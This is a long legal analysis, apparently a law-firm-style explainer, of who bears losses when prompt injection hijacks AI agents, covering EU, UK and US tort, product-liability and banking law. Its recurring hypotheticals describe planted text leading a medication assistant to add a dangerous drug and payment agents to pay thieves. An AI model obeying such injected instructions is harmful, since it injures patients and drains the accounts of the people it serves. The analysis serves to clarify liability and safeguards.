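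The exception for defendants who took responsibility for the claimant's affairs also covers those who gave information on which the claimant reasonably relied, which is how Moffatt recovered a financial loss. A bookkeeping firm whose agent pays clients' invoices would probably be covered too. The small business in the invoice case chose its own agent, so its claim against the developer would depend mostly on the terms of sale. Someone who had no dealings with the developer usually could not sue it in negligence for a purely financial loss.

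American courts differ on when a third party's crime relieves a company of liability. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), hackers stole data about 62,000 current and former employees of a Pennsylvania health system, and criminals used it to file false tax returns. The state's Supreme Court let the employees sue for their financial losses. It held that an employer that collects such data must take reasonable care to protect it, and that the hackers' crime did not remove this duty. A deployer that gives an agent access to customers' data or accounts looks a lot like that employer. The decision is less useful to a victim suing a developer that never collected anything from them.

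### Dividing the loss when the thief is missing

Suppose a court blames the thief for 70% of a $100,000 loss, the developer for 20% and the victim for 10%. Under joint and several liability, each wrongdoer owes the whole loss minus the victim's share, so the developer pays $90,000 and may try to recover some of it from the thief. Under several liability, each pays only its share, so the developer pays $20,000 and the victim does not recover the thief's $70,000.

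England generally uses joint liability. California uses it for economic losses such as lost money and medical bills. But under Proposition 51, which California voters passed in 1986, a defendant pays "non-economic damages", such as compensation for pain, only in proportion to its own fault (*Richards v. Owens-Illinois, Inc*, California Supreme Court, 1997). Texas generally limits a defendant's liability to its own share unless the defendant bears more than half of the responsibility. Defendants there can also ask a jury to assign blame to an unknown criminal.

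| Where the victim sues | Developer pays on $100,000 of lost money | Developer pays on $100,000 for pain |
|---|---|---|
| England | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| California | $90,000 | $20,000 |
| Texas | $20,000 | $20,000 |

The table assumes that the developer is liable. In California, the defrauded business may be unable to establish that liability because it lost only money, in which case it can't benefit from its better rule for dividing the loss. The injured patient doesn't face that obstacle, but may still lose most of the compensation for pain.

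Juries tend to blame criminals heavily. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a California jury assigned 75% of the fault for an assault to the attacker and 20% to the bar where it happened. If developers pay only their own share, a careless developer pays less when the jury puts more blame on the thief. The Restatement (Third) therefore recommends that anyone liable for failing to protect against a specific deliberate wrong also cover the wrongdoer's share, but not every state follows it.

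The victim's own share of the fault also matters. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* gives the taskforce's examples of users who ignore warnings or fail to step in when errors first appear. An owner who switched off payment approvals to save time would probably lose part of any award.

*Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018) did not involve AI but is close to the invoice case. A hacker used a seller's email account to send false bank details, and the buyer paid about $736,000 for twenty vehicles to the wrong account. A federal appeals court sent the case back for a trial on how much each side's carelessness had contributed to the loss, rather than automatically making the buyer pay again. A business whose AI agent paid the wrong account could use this reasoning if a thief had broken into the supplier's email, but would struggle to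 use it if the thief had only imitated the supplier.

### Is the host protected?

A victim might also sue whoever carried the planted text. Under Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, courts can't treat an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This gives an email provider or a code-hosting site a strong defence, generally even if someone had complained about the text. The protection doesn't cover a host that helped create the unlawful material, or a claim that has nothing to do with publishing. A bank therefore couldn't use Section 230 to avoid a refund merely because the planted line arrived in its payment data. Developers and deployers would also have trouble using it, because the complaint against them concerns what their agent did.

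The EU's Digital Services Act puts more conditions on a host's protection. A hosting service isn't liable for what a user stores unless it knows of the illegal content, or of facts that make the illegality apparent, and fails to remove it promptly. Hosts have no general duty to search for illegal content. They will seldom notice instructions hidden in white text on a white background, but a host that receives a precise report and leaves the text up risks losing its protection. Even then, the victim must find a rule of national law that makes the host liable.

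Neither law gives much protection to a clinic that sends out records somebody has altered. The records are the clinic's own, and a patient could argue that the clinic failed to secure them.

### Proposals to sort fault by control

Yao proposes that courts use the agent's log to classify each harmful step separately. Some steps are a means to the user's goal, though the user never approved them. For these, Yao asks who controlled the means, and the developer or deployer may be liable for letting the agent take a high-risk step without confirmation. Other steps pursue a new goal that the user never saw. Yao calls this a "computational frolic", after the rule that an employer isn't liable for what an employee does while off on private business. The user is then not liable, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design.

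Under this scheme, paying an invoice to a false account is a means to the user's goal of paying invoices, while an unrelated transfer to a stranger is a new goal. Injected instructions can blur that distinction. In the dinner example, the planted note presented the transfer to a stranger as a necessary step before the refund. If a court accepted that link, the thief's wording would help determine whether the developer was strictly liable. The comparison with a frolic is also strained, because current law treats the agent as a tool, and a tool has no private business to pursue. Yao's practical demands don't depend on this comparison. They include confirmation before risky acts and secure logs, with missing logs counting against whoever controlled them.

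Mukherjee and Chang keep existing doctrines and focus on evidence. They would examine how an AI system pursued goals, what it predicted and which safeguards it had, and treat these as stand-ins for human intent, foresight and care. A causal graph would then trace the harm back to developers, deployers and users. This approach could more easily account for a thief's role, since the planted text, the model's training and the missing payee list would each appear separately on the path to the payment. A judge or jury would still have to decide what percentage of the loss to assign to each.

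## When is an agent that obeys injected instructions a defective product?

A patient who can't prove that a developer was careless may still win by proving that the AI agent was defective. From 9 December 2026, a new EU law expressly applies this strict liability to software. Some American courts have begun to apply it to software case by case, while Britain still relies on a 1987 Act. The law in all three places mainly compensates for injury and damaged property, so a business that paid a false invoice could recover almost nothing. No court appears to have decided whether obeying injected instructions makes an agent defective.

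### What the EU directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a directive from 1985. Each member state must write the new rules into national law and may not make them stricter or looser except where the Directive allows it. The articles are binding, and the numbered recitals before them explain what the legislators meant.

Article 4 includes software in the definition of a product. Under recital 13, software is a product whether it is stored on a device or runs in the cloud, and providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. An assistant that a clinic uses through a web browser is therefore a product.

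Information isn't a product, though, and the developer in the clinic case might argue that its assistant only passed on bad information. In *VI v Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader suffered a skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. But the newspaper worked as newspapers normally do, whereas the assistant changed a patient's record because it followed instructions in a stranger's text. That is a fault in how the software runs, and recital 13 recognises that software can cause damage through the way it runs.

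### Who counts as the manufacturer

A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has it made, or sells it under their own name. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) states that a company that sells an agent under its own brand is therefore liable for its defects. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the whole product defective.

Suppose a health-software company builds the medication assistant on another company's language model. The patient can sue the software company, and can also sue the model's supplier if the model itself was defective. The supplier has a defence if the defect was due to the design of the finished product. It would argue that the software company let the model edit medication lists without any check.

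A clinic that only uses an AI assistant isn't a manufacturer, but a phone carrier that builds its own support agent is, because the definition includes developing a product for one's own use. A deployer can also become a manufacturer by substantially modifying a product without the developer's involvement. Removing an approval step and adding powers the developer never planned for might count as substantial modification, though changing an ordinary setting probably wouldn't.

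The Directive exempts free, open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. The volunteers behind an open-source agent framework would usually not be liable, but a company that built the framework into a commercial product would be liable for the framework's defects. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim against its importer or authorised representative in the EU.

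### When and where it applies

The Directive covers an agent that first goes on sale on or after 9 December 2026. It originally covered only products placed on the market after that date, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this to after 8 December.

An agent already on the market stays under the old rules unless somebody substantially modifies it. Where product safety law sets no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment didn't foresee, and also changes the hazard, adds a new one or increases the risk. Giving an older agent the power to edit medical records could easily meet both conditions. Replacing its model with one that resists injection better might not meet the second, so the safer agent could stay under the old rules.

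By late summer 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the Directive into national law, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve other states had prepared drafts, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament then passed a new law in October, as *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) announced. Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) reports that the new rules cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December.

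Other states will be late. *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (Sveriges riksdag, 2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the proposed starting date for Sweden's new product liability law. The Austrian government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

These delays matter because a directive doesn't by itself give one private party a claim against another. A patient in a state that missed the deadline must sue under existing national law, which courts have to interpret in line with the Directive as far as the national law's wording permits. If that fails, the patient may be able to claim compensation from the state for missing the deadline.

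### Why the patient can claim and the business can't

Only natural persons can claim under the Directive, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used exclusively for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the person doesn't use for work

The patient in the clinic case suffered a serious bleed, which is a personal injury. Article 6 also covers the resulting financial losses, such as medical bills and lost wages. Compensation for pain depends on national law.

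The business in the invoice case suffered only pure economic loss, which doesn't trigger liability by itself under recital 24. If the business is a company, its claim also fails because it isn't a natural person. A sole trader is a natural person but still can't recover the payment, and neither can the private user whose agent sent money to a thief before refunding a friend for dinner. The Directive excludes data used for professional purposes, so the business couldn't recover by arguing that the thief corrupted its payment data.

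A purely financial loss can be compensated if it results from damage to private data. If planted text made an agent delete somebody's family photographs, the owner could claim the cost of recovering them. Recital 20 distinguishes data leaks from destruction or corruption and leaves them to data protection law.

In the phone case, a customer who developed a medically recognised depression after losing their savings might claim for the illness and the wages lost because of it, but not for the savings. They would have to persuade a court that the defect caused the illness.

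### Is an agent that can be fooled defective?

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court looks at what the public at large may expect rather than what this patient expected. It must consider foreseeable use, the product's ability to learn, the effect of other connected products, and cybersecurity requirements relevant to safety. According to Recital 32, a cybersecurity vulnerability can make a product defective.

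Nobody knows how to build a model that ignores every planted instruction. The developer will argue that nobody is therefore entitled to expect one, but an English case decided under the 1985 directive suggests that this argument may not be enough. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the infection, but for part of the period no test could identify the infected bags. The High Court treated the impossibility of avoiding the infection as irrelevant and held the blood defective because the public expected clean blood. Later English judges have been less strict. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), a case about an artificial hip, the High Court thought that the ease of avoiding a risk could sometimes matter.

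The patient can make a less demanding argument than the one in the blood case. They can accept that any model will sometimes be fooled, but argue that the public may still expect an assistant that edits medication lists to have a check on outside records before they affect the list. Recital 30 gives life-sustaining medical devices as an example of products from which people may expect particular safety. Expectations should also be high for this assistant, because an error in a medication list can endanger a life. A court seems more likely to find a defect in a missing safeguard than in a small remaining failure rate.

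Under recital 31, a developer couldn't make an otherwise defective assistant safe by warning that it "may follow malicious instructions". But a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so a patient couldn't win just by showing that a rival model resisted more attacks. The comparison could still help the court decide what level of safety was reasonable to expect.

Recital 30 may also help later victims, because it lets a court find a product defective without examining it if it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective. Copies of the same software version are identical, so if one patient wins, the next claim could be much easier. The developer could reply that each clinic had configured the assistant differently.

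### Can the developer say that nobody knew?

The manufacturer has a defence if no one could have discovered the defect using the most advanced knowledge available. The defence does not cover a discoverable defect merely because no one could fix it. Prompt injection is too well known for a developer to call it undiscoverable, even if the wording of a particular attack is new.

The defence might work for a wholly new type of attack. Even then, the developer would have to consider what became known while the product was under its control, which lasts for as long as the developer can supply updates. States may also remove the defence, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it.

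A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. Article 11 removes this defence if the defect was due to software under the manufacturer's control, or to the lack of an update needed for safety. The Directive doesn't require anyone to issue updates, but a developer that doesn't fix a known vulnerability may have to pay for the resulting injuries.

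A&O Shearman's *Update on product liability law* notes that, under the German bill, customers who fail to install an update may be at fault and receive less compensation. This will rarely help the developer of a cloud-based agent, because the developer installs the updates. A patient also has no control over the clinic's software.

### The thief's share of the blame

Under Article 13, the Directive's most important rule for injection cases, a manufacturer's liability isn't reduced even if someone else's act also helped cause the damage. Recital 55 gives the example of a third party exploiting a product's cybersecurity vulnerability, which is a fair description of someone injecting instructions into an agent.

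Suppose the patient loses €100,000, and a court finds the attacker 70% to blame, the clinic 20% and the developer 10%. If the assistant was defective, the developer owes the patient the full €100,000. It can then try to recover part of this from the clinic under national law.

The patient must still prove that the product was defective. A successful attack doesn't prove this, since a criminal can defeat a reasonably secure product. The court may reduce the compensation if the patient was careless, for example by ignoring a pharmacist's warning about the drug.

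### Proving it without understanding the model

The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The patient may know only that a drug appeared on a list and that a bleed followed, but the Directive makes proof easier in several ways.

Once the patient shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the assistant's logs, injection test results and reports of earlier attacks. The developer may have to compile this material into a form the court can understand, though the judge can protect trade secrets. If the developer fails to disclose the required evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective.

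The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. Recital 46 compares an obvious malfunction to a glass bottle that explodes. Reading outside records is an ordinary use of the assistant, and adding a drug because of an instruction in a hidden note looks like a malfunction. The developer would answer that an attack isn't ordinary use. The patient has a decent argument, but the bottle comparison fits better when the cause of the failure is plain.

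If the complexity of the case makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. Under recital 48, a claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works to benefit from this rule. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make the rule easier to use, and that courts may have to decide whether the Directive permits that wording. If the patient proves a defect and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

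A patient who sues only the developer may have trouble getting some of the evidence. The clinic might hold the altered record and part of the log, and the Directive's disclosure rules apply only to the parties to the case. The patient would have to rely on national procedural law to get that evidence from the clinic.

### Security laws as a measure of safety

Two other EU laws help define how secure an agent should be. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk, and its Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses, including through inputs designed to make a model err. That description fits injected instructions, although the article doesn't name them. High-risk systems must also be able to keep logs automatically. The *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for connected hardware and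 software.

The EU has delayed the AI Act's duties through an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) describes the law, and CADE Project's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* gives the new dates.

| Rules | Main duties apply from | Medication assistant | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
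| AI Act, AI in products regulated by the safety laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 | Probably covered if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment | Not covered |
| Cyber Resilience Act | 11 December 2027 | Not covered if it is a medical device | Covered if it includes software that the customer installs, doubtful if it runs only in the cloud |

The entry for medical devices could still change. According to Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, the European Commission is due to lift some of the AI Act's high-risk requirements by 2 August 2027 where other laws already contain equivalent ones.

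If a developer breaks one of these rules once it applies, and the rule is meant to prevent the kind of injury the patient suffered, the court must presume that the product is defective. A patient injured in early 2027, before these rules apply, could cite them only as evidence of what the public may reasonably expect, alongside existing law on medical devices.

The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, where their risk assessment makes this requirement applicable. Read literally, this might ban every agent that reads strangers' text, since developers know that injected instructions can sometimes fool all of them. Regulators will probably accept a well-contained risk, but they haven't settled the point.

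Even a clear breach wouldn't help the business in the invoice case to claim under the Directive, which doesn't cover its kind of loss. A breach might help with a negligence claim under national law. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped more by making fault easier to prove in claims over AI, including claims by companies and for financial loss where national law allowed them. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission proposed these rules in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while centre-right members opposed more regulation.

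### American design-defect law

American product law differs by state. The Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. Many states use some version of this test. California law is more favorable to claimants. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. A claimant can also win by showing that the product was less safe than ordinary consumers expect.

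In the clinic case, the patient could propose an assistant that keeps drugs from outside records on a separate list until a clinician confirms them. An expert would have to show that this design was feasible and would probably have prevented the bleed. The developer would object to the time confirmation would take. A court would then weigh the design's drawbacks and benefits much as it does in a negligence case, so this form of strict liability is less strict than its name suggests.

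*Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988) is probably the product-tampering case closest to prompt injection. A woman died after taking Tylenol capsules that someone had laced with cyanide. The packaging had three tamper-resistant features, and a federal court in New York found it neither defective nor negligently designed, because no packaging could stop every determined tamperer. A developer that had built in several layers of protection could make the same argument, but it would be weaker for one that relied on the model alone, which would be more like selling the capsules in an unsealed bottle.

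### Is software a product in America?

Courts have traditionally treated software as a service or as information, and reserved strict liability for physical goods. *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020) concerned a man who shot someone dead days after a court, using a risk-scoring algorithm, released him from custody. A federal appeals court held that the algorithm wasn't a product under New Jersey law, partly because it provided information and guidance.

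*Garcia v. Character Technologies* had the opposite outcome. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to chatbots, after her 14-year-old son took his own life. In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) let most of the case proceed. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* explains that the court treated the app as a product as far as the claim concerned its design, but not as far as it concerned the ideas and expressions within the app.

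This distinction suits a claim over a hijacked agent quite well. The patient would complain that the assistant's design let it act on outside text without a check. The developer might reply that the harm came from the words in a medication list, as with a misleading book, but the patient would be objecting to how the software changed the list.

The ruling also matters to companies that supply models to other developers. Garcia also sued Google, and Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes the court's finding that her allegations supported the theory that Google "substantially participated in integrating its models" into the app. A supplier that helps build a medication assistant is therefore more exposed to liability than one that only sells access to a model.

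The decision has limited weight because the court had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warns that early wins like this may give claimants "false hope". Still, the decision fits a wider trend. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) places it alongside federal litigation over social media, in which the companies also argued that their platforms were services. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) describe courts as moving from treating AI platforms as services to treating them as products. A patient's chances will depend heavily on the state, though. In 2023, a California state judge refused to apply strict product liability to social media platforms, but she let negligence claims continue.

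Even if its agent is a product, the business in the invoice case usually can't recover pure economic loss through strict liability. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), which concerned faulty ship turbines, the US Supreme Court reasoned that commercial parties can allocate such risks in their contracts. The case differs from a theft because the turbines damaged only themselves, but the same reasoning would count against a business that chose its own payment agent.

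Congress could change this. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and create a federal claim against their developers. The bill as introduced counts financial injury as harm, so it might help victims who lost only money. Congress hasn't passed it, and it will lapse if it is still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. But interest in the subject has grown. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators from both parties have pushed for civil and criminal liability when people misuse advanced models.

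### Britain's 1987 Act

The Consumer Protection Act 1987, which put the old EU directive into British law, still applies in Great Britain. Under the Act, a product is defective if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect, so arguments about the medication assistant would begin much as they do in the EU.

The patient's claim might fail before that point, because the Act defines a product as "any goods or electricity" and doesn't mention software. Software built into a physical device is probably covered as part of the device, but an assistant that runs in the cloud may not be. In *Computer Associates v The Software Incubator* (2018), the Court of Appeal held that software delivered electronically wasn't goods under the separate law on commercial agents. The EU's Court of Justice disagreed in the same case in 2021. An English court could follow either view, and a patient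 who lost on this point would have to prove negligence.

If the Act does apply, the developer can raise a defence for undiscoverable defects similar to the EU's, with the same difficulty that injection is a well-known problem. But the patient would get none of the Directive's new presumptions, and the Act has no equivalent of the Directive's rules on missing updates. Whether software counts as goods makes little difference in the invoice case, because the Act covers only death, injury and damage to private property, so the business can't use it to recover a payment.

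The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, began reviewing the Act in 2025, including how it applies to software and AI. Any change would need new legislation. But Northern Ireland must implement the EU Directive even though it isn't in the EU, as CMS's *Transposition Time* notes. Once it does, a patient in Belfast will have a clearer claim than a patient in London injured by the same assistant.

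## Must a US bank refund a payment made by a hijacked agent?

Product liability law rarely helps someone who has lost only money, so most victims of a hijacked payment will turn to their bank. In the United States, the bank's duty to refund depends on how the payment was made. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 covers most electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts, and the Truth in Lending Act covers credit cards. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code covers transfers from business accounts and most wires. Credit card holders have the best chance of a refund, and businesses that pay from a bank account have the worst. For consumers' bank accounts, the answer depends largely on how the word "furnished" in the 1978 Act applies to a customer who gives an AI agent a password. No court or regulator appears to have applied any of these rules to an agent that obeyed injected instructions.

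### When a consumer's transfer is unauthorised

Regulation E contains the detailed rules under the 1978 Act. It covers debit card payments, online transfers and payments through apps such as Zelle, if they involve accounts that people hold mainly for personal or household purposes. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it.

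But a transfer isn't unauthorised if the consumer "furnished" the card, code or other means of access to the person who initiated it. This exception lasts until the consumer tells the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorised. Under the official commentary on the regulation, a customer who lends a relative a debit card to take out $100 bears the whole loss if the relative takes $1,000.

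The exception doesn't cover thieves who obtain a card or code by robbery or fraud, so their transfers are unauthorised. In 2021 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, confirmed that this protects customers who are tricked by a caller into reading out a login code. Courts have generally not protected customers who are tricked into sending the money themselves, because the customer then initiated the transfer.

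A customer who promptly reports an unauthorised transfer owes little or nothing. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025), a guide from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, explains the limits. A customer who reports a lost or stolen card or password within two business days of discovering the loss owes at most $50. A customer who reports later can owe up to $500, but anything above $50 must come from transfers that a prompt report would have stopped. If no card or password was lost or stolen, the customer owes nothing for transfers made up to 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing the first unauthorised transfer. After that, the customer can owe the full amount of any further transfers that an earlier report would have prevented.

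A customer's carelessness doesn't raise these limits. Benton notes that a bank can't make customers bear more of a loss for writing a PIN on their debit card, so it presumably can't do so for choosing a badly secured agent.

In court, the bank must prove that the customer authorised the transfer or that the bank may charge the customer under these limits. Before that, the bank normally has ten business days to investigate, or up to 45 days if it provisionally credits the money.

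### Did the customer furnish access to the thief?

Suppose a customer gives an agent her bank password so it can pay household bills, and planted text makes the agent send $4,000 to a thief.

The bank will argue that the customer must bear the loss. She gave her password to the agent's developer, which is a "person" under Regulation E because the definition includes companies. The developer's software then went beyond what she wanted, much like the relative who took out too much cash. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a law firm's briefing, considers it "largely settled" that someone who hands over credentials, whether to a human or an AI, is responsible for what follows. The firm makes exceptions for a customer who has revoked the access and a bank that broke its own security procedures. The bank can also compare the agent to a friend who is holding your debit card. If a con man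 persuades the friend to pay him, your friend initiated the payment and you furnished the card.

The customer will answer that the thief initiated the transfer, since he chose the recipient and the amount, and that she never furnished him with anything. American law generally treats software such as the agent as an instrument of whoever uses it, and the thief was using it when the transfer was made. Her best comparison is with malware. If a criminal's program takes over a laptop while the bank's website is open and sends a payment, she can argue that the laptop's owner did not furnish access by saving her password in the browser.

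A New York case, *Ognibene v. Citibank* (1981), gives her some support. A man standing between two cash machines pretended to be on the phone to the bank about a fault. He watched a customer type his code, then asked to borrow the customer's card to test the other machine, and withdrew $400. The court held that the withdrawals were unauthorised because the customer, although he had handed over the card, hadn't knowingly furnished the code.

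Her argument has two weak points. The man at the cash machine had the card and the code, whereas a thief who plants text may never learn the password, so the commentary on access obtained by fraud doesn't quite fit. The bank can also accept that the agent was her tool and argue that she therefore initiated the payment through it, in which case the bank wouldn't need the exception. She could reply that a cheque is still forged if the forger uses the account holder's pen.

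The bank's position is less settled than Goodwin suggests, at least for injected instructions. The firm's example is an agent that books a flight with an impractically short connection, which involves no hijacking. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, is more cautious and has described a possible gap in the Act, saying the limit on consumers' liability "may not apply when agents are involved".

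A court's answer may well depend on how the payment relates to what the user asked the agent to do. In the dinner example, the transfer to a stranger had nothing to do with the user's request, so it is natural to say that the thief initiated it. If the agent pays a false electricity bill, the customer has a weaker case, because she asked it to pay bills and a friend doing the same job might also have been deceived. The burden of proof would help her in a close case, but she would still want the agent's log to show that planted text caused the payment, and the developer probably holds that log.

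How the agent reached the account should also matter. A customer who types her password into an outside agent has plainly given somebody a means of access. It is less clear that she has done so if the agent runs on her own computer, in a browser where she has already logged in. If planted text hijacks the bank's own assistant, she has given no outsider a means of access, and the bank chose the agent.

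The table shows who would bear the $4,000 under each view of the law.

| How the law treats the transfer | Customer pays | Bank refunds |
|---|---|---|
| The customer furnished access to whoever initiated it | $4,000 | Nothing |
| Unauthorised, nobody stole the password, and the customer reports it within 60 days of the statement | Nothing | $4,000 |
| Unauthorised with a stolen password, and the money left before the customer knew | Up to $50 | At least $3,950 |
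| Unauthorised with a stolen password, and the customer knew but waited more than two business days, during which time a report would have stopped the transfer | $500 | $3,500 |

A hijacked agent can use the password without anyone having stolen it, so the customer could argue that she owes nothing. The $500 figure would rarely apply to a single payment, because people usually discover a theft after the money has gone. It would matter if she learned of the hijacking but left the agent connected to her account.

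Under Regulation E, a bank also has notice once it becomes aware of circumstances that would reasonably lead it to believe that an unauthorised transfer may occur. A bank that saw an agent behaving strangely in an account and did nothing would therefore struggle to blame the customer for reporting late. This wouldn't help the customer if a court decided that she had furnished access, because that exception ends only when the consumer herself notifies the bank.

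### Credit cards

Under Regulation Z, a credit card charge is unauthorized if the person who used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. The cardholder owes at most $50 for an unauthorized charge. The card issuer again has the burden of proof.

Apparent authority can cover someone who disobeys the cardholder. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company let a pilot use its fuel card for some of its jet's flights, but he charged about $89,000 of fuel for others. A federal appeals court refused to cap the company's liability at $50, because fuel sellers had good reason to think he was allowed to use the card. Goodwin likewise considers the test arguably broad enough to cover an agent that exceeds its actual authority.

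That reasoning protects an honest shop, as in the laptop example, but not a thief who runs a fake shop and hijacks the agent. The commentary on Regulation Z also treats a transaction as unauthorised if someone initiated it through fraud without obtaining the card. This rule fits injected instructions better than anything in Regulation E, so a cardholder whose agent spends $4,000 at a fake shop should owe no more than $50.

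The cardholder can also dispute a charge for goods that never arrived. A fake shop delivers nothing, so the dispute could succeed even if the agent had authority to buy. Goodwin points out that in practice the merchant then bears the loss, not the card issuer. If the merchant is a thief who has disappeared, the loss may fall on the company that processed the merchant's payments.

The $50 cap also protects businesses, unless an organisation has ten or more employee cards and has agreed with the issuer to accept more liability. If the small business in the invoice case were in the United States, it would therefore be much better off if its agent had paid by credit card rather than from the bank account.

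### Business accounts and wire transfers

Regulation E doesn't cover business accounts. Article 4A, which every state has adopted, governs electronic payments that a business orders from its bank account, as well as most wires. Its central idea is that a bank and its customer can agree in advance on how to check that an order is real.

A court would begin with ordinary agency law. If the customer authorised the order, or agency law otherwise binds the customer to it, the customer pays. If the order was unauthorised, the customer still pays if three conditions hold:

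- the bank and customer had agreed on a security procedure, such as a password and a code
- the procedure was a "commercially reasonable" way to guard against unauthorised orders
- the bank proves that it followed the procedure in good faith, along with any written instruction from the customer limiting which orders it could accept

The court judges whether the procedure was reasonable by considering the customer's size and usual payments, the wishes the customer expressed, the alternatives the bank offered, and the procedures similar banks and customers use. Even if the procedure was reasonable, the customer can recover by proving that the fraud came neither through anyone it had entrusted with payments nor through its own systems or information. That is very hard to prove when the customer's own agent sent the order.

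Two decisions on stolen passwords show how the test works. In *Patco Construction v. People's United Bank* (2012), thieves took about $589,000 from a building company's account in six payments over seven days. The bank's software scored the payments as unusually risky, but nobody at the bank reviewed them or called the customer. The bank had also set its system to ask security questions on almost every payment, which gave malware more chances to record the answers. A federal appeals court held that the bank's security procedure wasn't commercially reasonable.

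In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), by contrast, another federal appeals court held that the customer had to bear the loss. Thieves had wired $440,000 from a property-closing company's account to Cyprus. The company had turned down in writing the bank's offer of "dual control", under which one employee enters a payment and another approves it.

The business in the invoice case would probably lose under Article 4A. It gave its agent authority to pay invoices, so a court could find the order authorised without considering security. If the court did consider security, it would see that the agent had logged in correctly. A payment of about $1,000 to a supplier's name is also far less suspicious than the payments in *Patco*, though the new account number might have been a warning sign. If the bank had offered to hold payments to new accounts until a second person approved them, and the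 owner had declined so that the agent could work alone, the case would be much like *Choice Escrow*.

A written instruction could change this. If the business had told its bank to pay only accounts on an approved list, and the bank had accepted that restriction, the bank couldn't rely on the security procedure after paying an account that wasn't on the list. The list would block most false payments and make the bank liable for any that got through.

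The business also can't expect much from the bank that received the money. *Studco v. 1st Advantage* (2025) is nearly the same as the invoice case, except that an employee took the place of the agent. A metal manufacturer followed a fraudster's emailed instructions and sent about $559,000 to what it thought was a supplier's new account. The name on the payments didn't match the account holder, and the receiving credit union's software had flagged this, but nobody read the warnings. A federal appeals court held that the credit union wasn't liable because it didn't actually know about the mismatch.

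Consumers who send wires may face the same rules, because the 1978 Act excludes transfers over networks meant mainly for banks and businesses. Under Citibank's wire terms, the customer agrees that the bank will send the money after "a successful sign on" with the customer's credentials, plus any extra code the bank may require. A hijacked agent with the password could sign on, and one that can also read the customer's text messages could enter a code sent by text. In January 2025, a federal judge in New York allowed a claim to proceed that the Act protects the part of a wire between the consumer and their own bank. If higher courts accept that view, the $50 limit could apply to many more hijacked payments.

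### October 2026: banks restrict outside agents

Personal agents that could handle money became available to many people in autumn 2026. In September, Meta launched one called Muse, which lets users connect their financial accounts through the data company Plaid (Hong, 2026, *'You don't want rogue agents'*). On 13 October, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, announced that the bank was blocking outside agents from customers' accounts because they were "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan".

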